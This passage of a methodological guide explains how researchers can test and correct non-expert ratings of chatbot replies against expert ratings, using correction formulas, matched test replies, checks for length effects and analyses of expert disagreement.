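| Prediction-powered inference | 30 points (15 to 45) | 30 points (20 to 40) |

With the less accurate raters, the correction formula gives a wider interval than the expert ratings alone, and prediction-powered inference gives one that is only slightly narrower. With accurate raters, adding the 600 non-expert ratings narrows the interval by more than a third.

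Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for the correction formula to be more precise than expert ratings alone, even with an unlimited number of cheap ratings. The formula still works when the technique is more common in the expert sample than in the study, whereas prediction-powered inference in its basic form needs an expert sample that represents the study.

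Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, allows some replies to have a higher chance of selection than others, provided that the researchers know each chance and none is zero. They first train a statistical model to predict the expert rating from the non-expert ratings and other information, such as length. Each reply that the experts didn't see keeps its predicted rating. The others get:

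corrected rating = predicted rating + (expert rating − predicted rating) / chance of selection

If the prediction is 1.5, the expert rating is 1 and the chance of selection was one in five, the corrected rating is 1.5 − 0.5 / 0.2 = −1. This is too low to make sense as a rating of that reply because the prediction error counts five times, once for the reply itself and four times for similar replies that the experts didn't see. Over the whole set, the average of the corrected ratings is right even if the predictions are poor. Researchers can also use the corrected ratings in a regression, for example to test whether a chatbot reframes less when people write longer messages.

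Both methods treat the expert ratings as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the second to studies in which a senior person settles only some of the cases. In its simulations, a practical range was to have people check 10% to 20% of the texts and send 10% to 25% of those to the senior person, mainly the ones on which labels disagreed. The method may fail if nobody recorded how the cases were chosen, so picking "interesting" replies by hand for the experts makes a valid correction difficult.

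Researchers can use a pilot to estimate how many expert ratings they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for this. A study with many chatbots or criteria may need fewer expert ratings for each. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) found that sharing information between related tasks can narrow confidence intervals considerably when expert ratings are scarce.

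### Test replies matched for warmth and length

Reframing and warmth tend to occur together in real replies, so non-experts may be judging warmth even when their ratings of reframing match the experts' well. Researchers can separate the two by writing replies in which they vary separately. In this example, someone applied for a job two weeks ago, has heard nothing and is sure that the employer laughed at the application. The message also mentions that applications closed yesterday. Each reply has 20 words.

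| | Reframes (level 3) | Does not reframe (level 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "I'm so sorry, waiting is awful. The advert closed only yesterday, so they may not have read your application yet." | "I'm so sorry, waiting is awful. You hoped so much for this job, and anyone would feel hurt by silence." |
| Plain | "Applications closed only yesterday. The employer may not have read yours yet, because many start reading after the closing date." | "Two weeks have passed. Send your application to other employers this week, and ask a colleague to check it first." |

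Suppose the non-experts' average scores for the warm replies are 2.8 with reframing and 1.4 without it, and for the plain replies 1.6 and 0.2. Adding reframing raises the score by 1.4 points when it should raise it by 3, and adding warmth raises it by 1.2 points when it should make no difference. These raters respond to warmth almost as strongly as to reframing.

One set of four replies proves little, because raters may react to something peculiar to this situation. Twenty messages with four replies each would be a better test. Each rater should see only one reply to each message, since seeing all four would make the difference obvious. Experts need to confirm the levels, and a separate group should rate warmth to check that the replies match as intended.

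Raters who fail this test need more training or a clearer guideline. Passing it is weaker evidence, because replies written for a test are usually tidier than real ones. A rater may recognise a reframe that takes up half of a 20-word reply but miss the same sentence in the middle of a long reply.

### Do the scores follow length or fluency?

Researchers can look for similar problems in the real replies by comparing the non-experts' scores with the reference ratings, the word counts, and other people's ratings of warmth and fluency. If the scores correlate more strongly with length than with the reference ratings, they are probably measuring length.

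A high correlation with length is not enough to show a problem, because a reply that gives a reason for another view needs more words. The question is whether longer replies get higher scores from non-experts when the reference rating is the same. Suppose non-expert scores correlate at 0.50 with the reference rating and 0.45 with length, and the reference rating correlates at only 0.20 with length. The correlation between non-expert scores and length, with the reference rating held constant, is then:

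(0.45 − 0.50 × 0.20) / √((1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.20²)) = 0.41

Length itself therefore seems to affect the scores. Some of the remaining correlation may come from errors in the reference ratings, for example if the experts overlooked reframes in the longest replies. Rereading a few long replies that non-experts scored much higher than the experts did could reveal such errors.

Length can also explain differences between systems. Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 soothed more when it wrote as a therapist than when it wrote as a friend, but the difference was no longer reliable once they adjusted for length. The differences in reframing and endorsement remained.

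### When experts disagree

Experts disagree too, which is an obvious objection to expert review. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four language models to invented messages about mental health. They scored eight qualities from 1 to 5 after a 90-minute calibration session. The ICC for one rater was between 0.09 and 0.30, and the psychiatrists disagreed more on replies about suicide and self-harm than on those about attention disorders.

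The lowest figure was for how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 and explained in an interview that only replies that reminded the person they were talking to an AI deserved a high score. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and the average of those scores, 3, reflects neither psychiatrist's view.

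Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different clinical philosophies, which better measurement can't reconcile. The interviews support the claim that these philosophies led the psychiatrists to use different standards. But the two standards are easy to turn into separate questions, such as "Does the reply say that it comes from an AI?" and "Does it suggest professional help?" The psychiatrists would probably agree on the answers even if they still disagreed about which question matters.

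Bentley and colleagues used questions of this kind, and their clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77 on a similar subject. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, and fixed rules turned the answers into ratings. The form may not fully explain the agreement, because the six clinicians worked for the same company and may have shared its approach. The rules could also raise agreement. For instance, if a conversation contained no sign of risk, the other four ratings automatically became "not relevant", so agreement on one judgement counted as agreement on five.

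Experts may also be unable to explain their standards fully. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), Lin, Hirota and colleagues tried to make a small language model reproduce nine experts' scores for business proposals. When they added an expert's stated criteria to information about the expert's background, the model's scores matched less well for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words, or that the criteria they described afterwards differed from the ones they had used. The method used to adjust the model may also have handled written rules badly.

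When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, although none moved by more than one point. The set may have been small, since every reported percentage is a multiple of 12.5%. Even so, we can't expect a non-expert to match an expert more consistently than the expert matches their own earlier scores.

The model matched about a third of the experts' scores for technical validity and specificity, but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the evidence for each criterion is in the proposal itself. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because the model also did relatively well on it, even though judging it often takes outside knowledge. Still, the explanation is encouraging for rating reframing, because the evidence is in the message and the reply.

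If experts disagree about reframing, researchers should first ask them which words they relied on. Researchers can also have each expert rescore about 20 replies a few weeks later. If an expert's old and new scores differ as much as that expert's scores differ from a colleague's, the expert probably finds the criterion unclear. If each expert scores consistently but the experts still disagree, they are applying different standards.

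An unclear criterion needs a better definition. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) revise their standards when alpha between experts falls below 0.67. Two experts who had not helped write the standards then reached an alpha of 0.83 when they classified the sources that language models cited in answers about the news.

If experts apply different standards, it may help to split the criterion into more specific questions. If the experts still disagree, Goldfarb and colleagues ask a larger group and, if necessary, take a majority vote. This produces a single rating but, as they acknowledge, hides the disagreement. A study of reframing could instead report its result under each expert's standard. If the same chatbot scores higher under each standard, the disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion.

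### When readers are the better standard

If a criterion concerns the experience of the people who received the text, such as whether they felt understood, researchers should compare the non-experts' ratings with those people's own ratings rather than with experts' ratings.

To learn whether a reframe helped, researchers have to follow up with the people who received the replies, because neither experts nor recipients can tell from the text alone. A person may like a reply but feel no better the next day, or resist a new view at first and accept it later.

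### Deciding what to do with the ratings

Researchers should decide before the review what results would make them trust the ratings. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose whichever correction gives the most favourable answer. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when the checks show problems.

The experts' agreement comes first, because the other results mean little without a dependable reference.

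| Result of the review | Decision |
|---|---|
| Experts disagree often, or change their own scores | Revise the criterion and repeat the review with new replies |
| Non-experts match an expert about as well as another expert does, with similar errors on both chatbots and little effect of warmth or length | Use the ratings |
| Non-experts make clear errors, but their ratings still narrow the interval when combined with a random expert sample from each chatbot | Correct the ratings, and report the results before and after |
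| The ratings are sound for only part of the question | Narrow the claim to that part |
| The ratings mostly follow something else, or add almost nothing to the expert sample | Give the task to experts |

A narrower claim can still be useful. If raters recognise reframing but confuse levels 2 and 3, researchers can report how often each chatbot reframes, but not how well. If the raters' errors are similar on both chatbots but the expert sample is too small for a precise correction, researchers can report which chatbot reframes more without saying by how much.

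Raters with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.86 belong in the last row, at least for the study with 120 expert ratings. Their 600 ratings narrowed the interval only slightly, from 14–46 points to 15–45. The researchers could report the expert ratings alone, or retrain the non-experts and test them again on replies they haven't seen.
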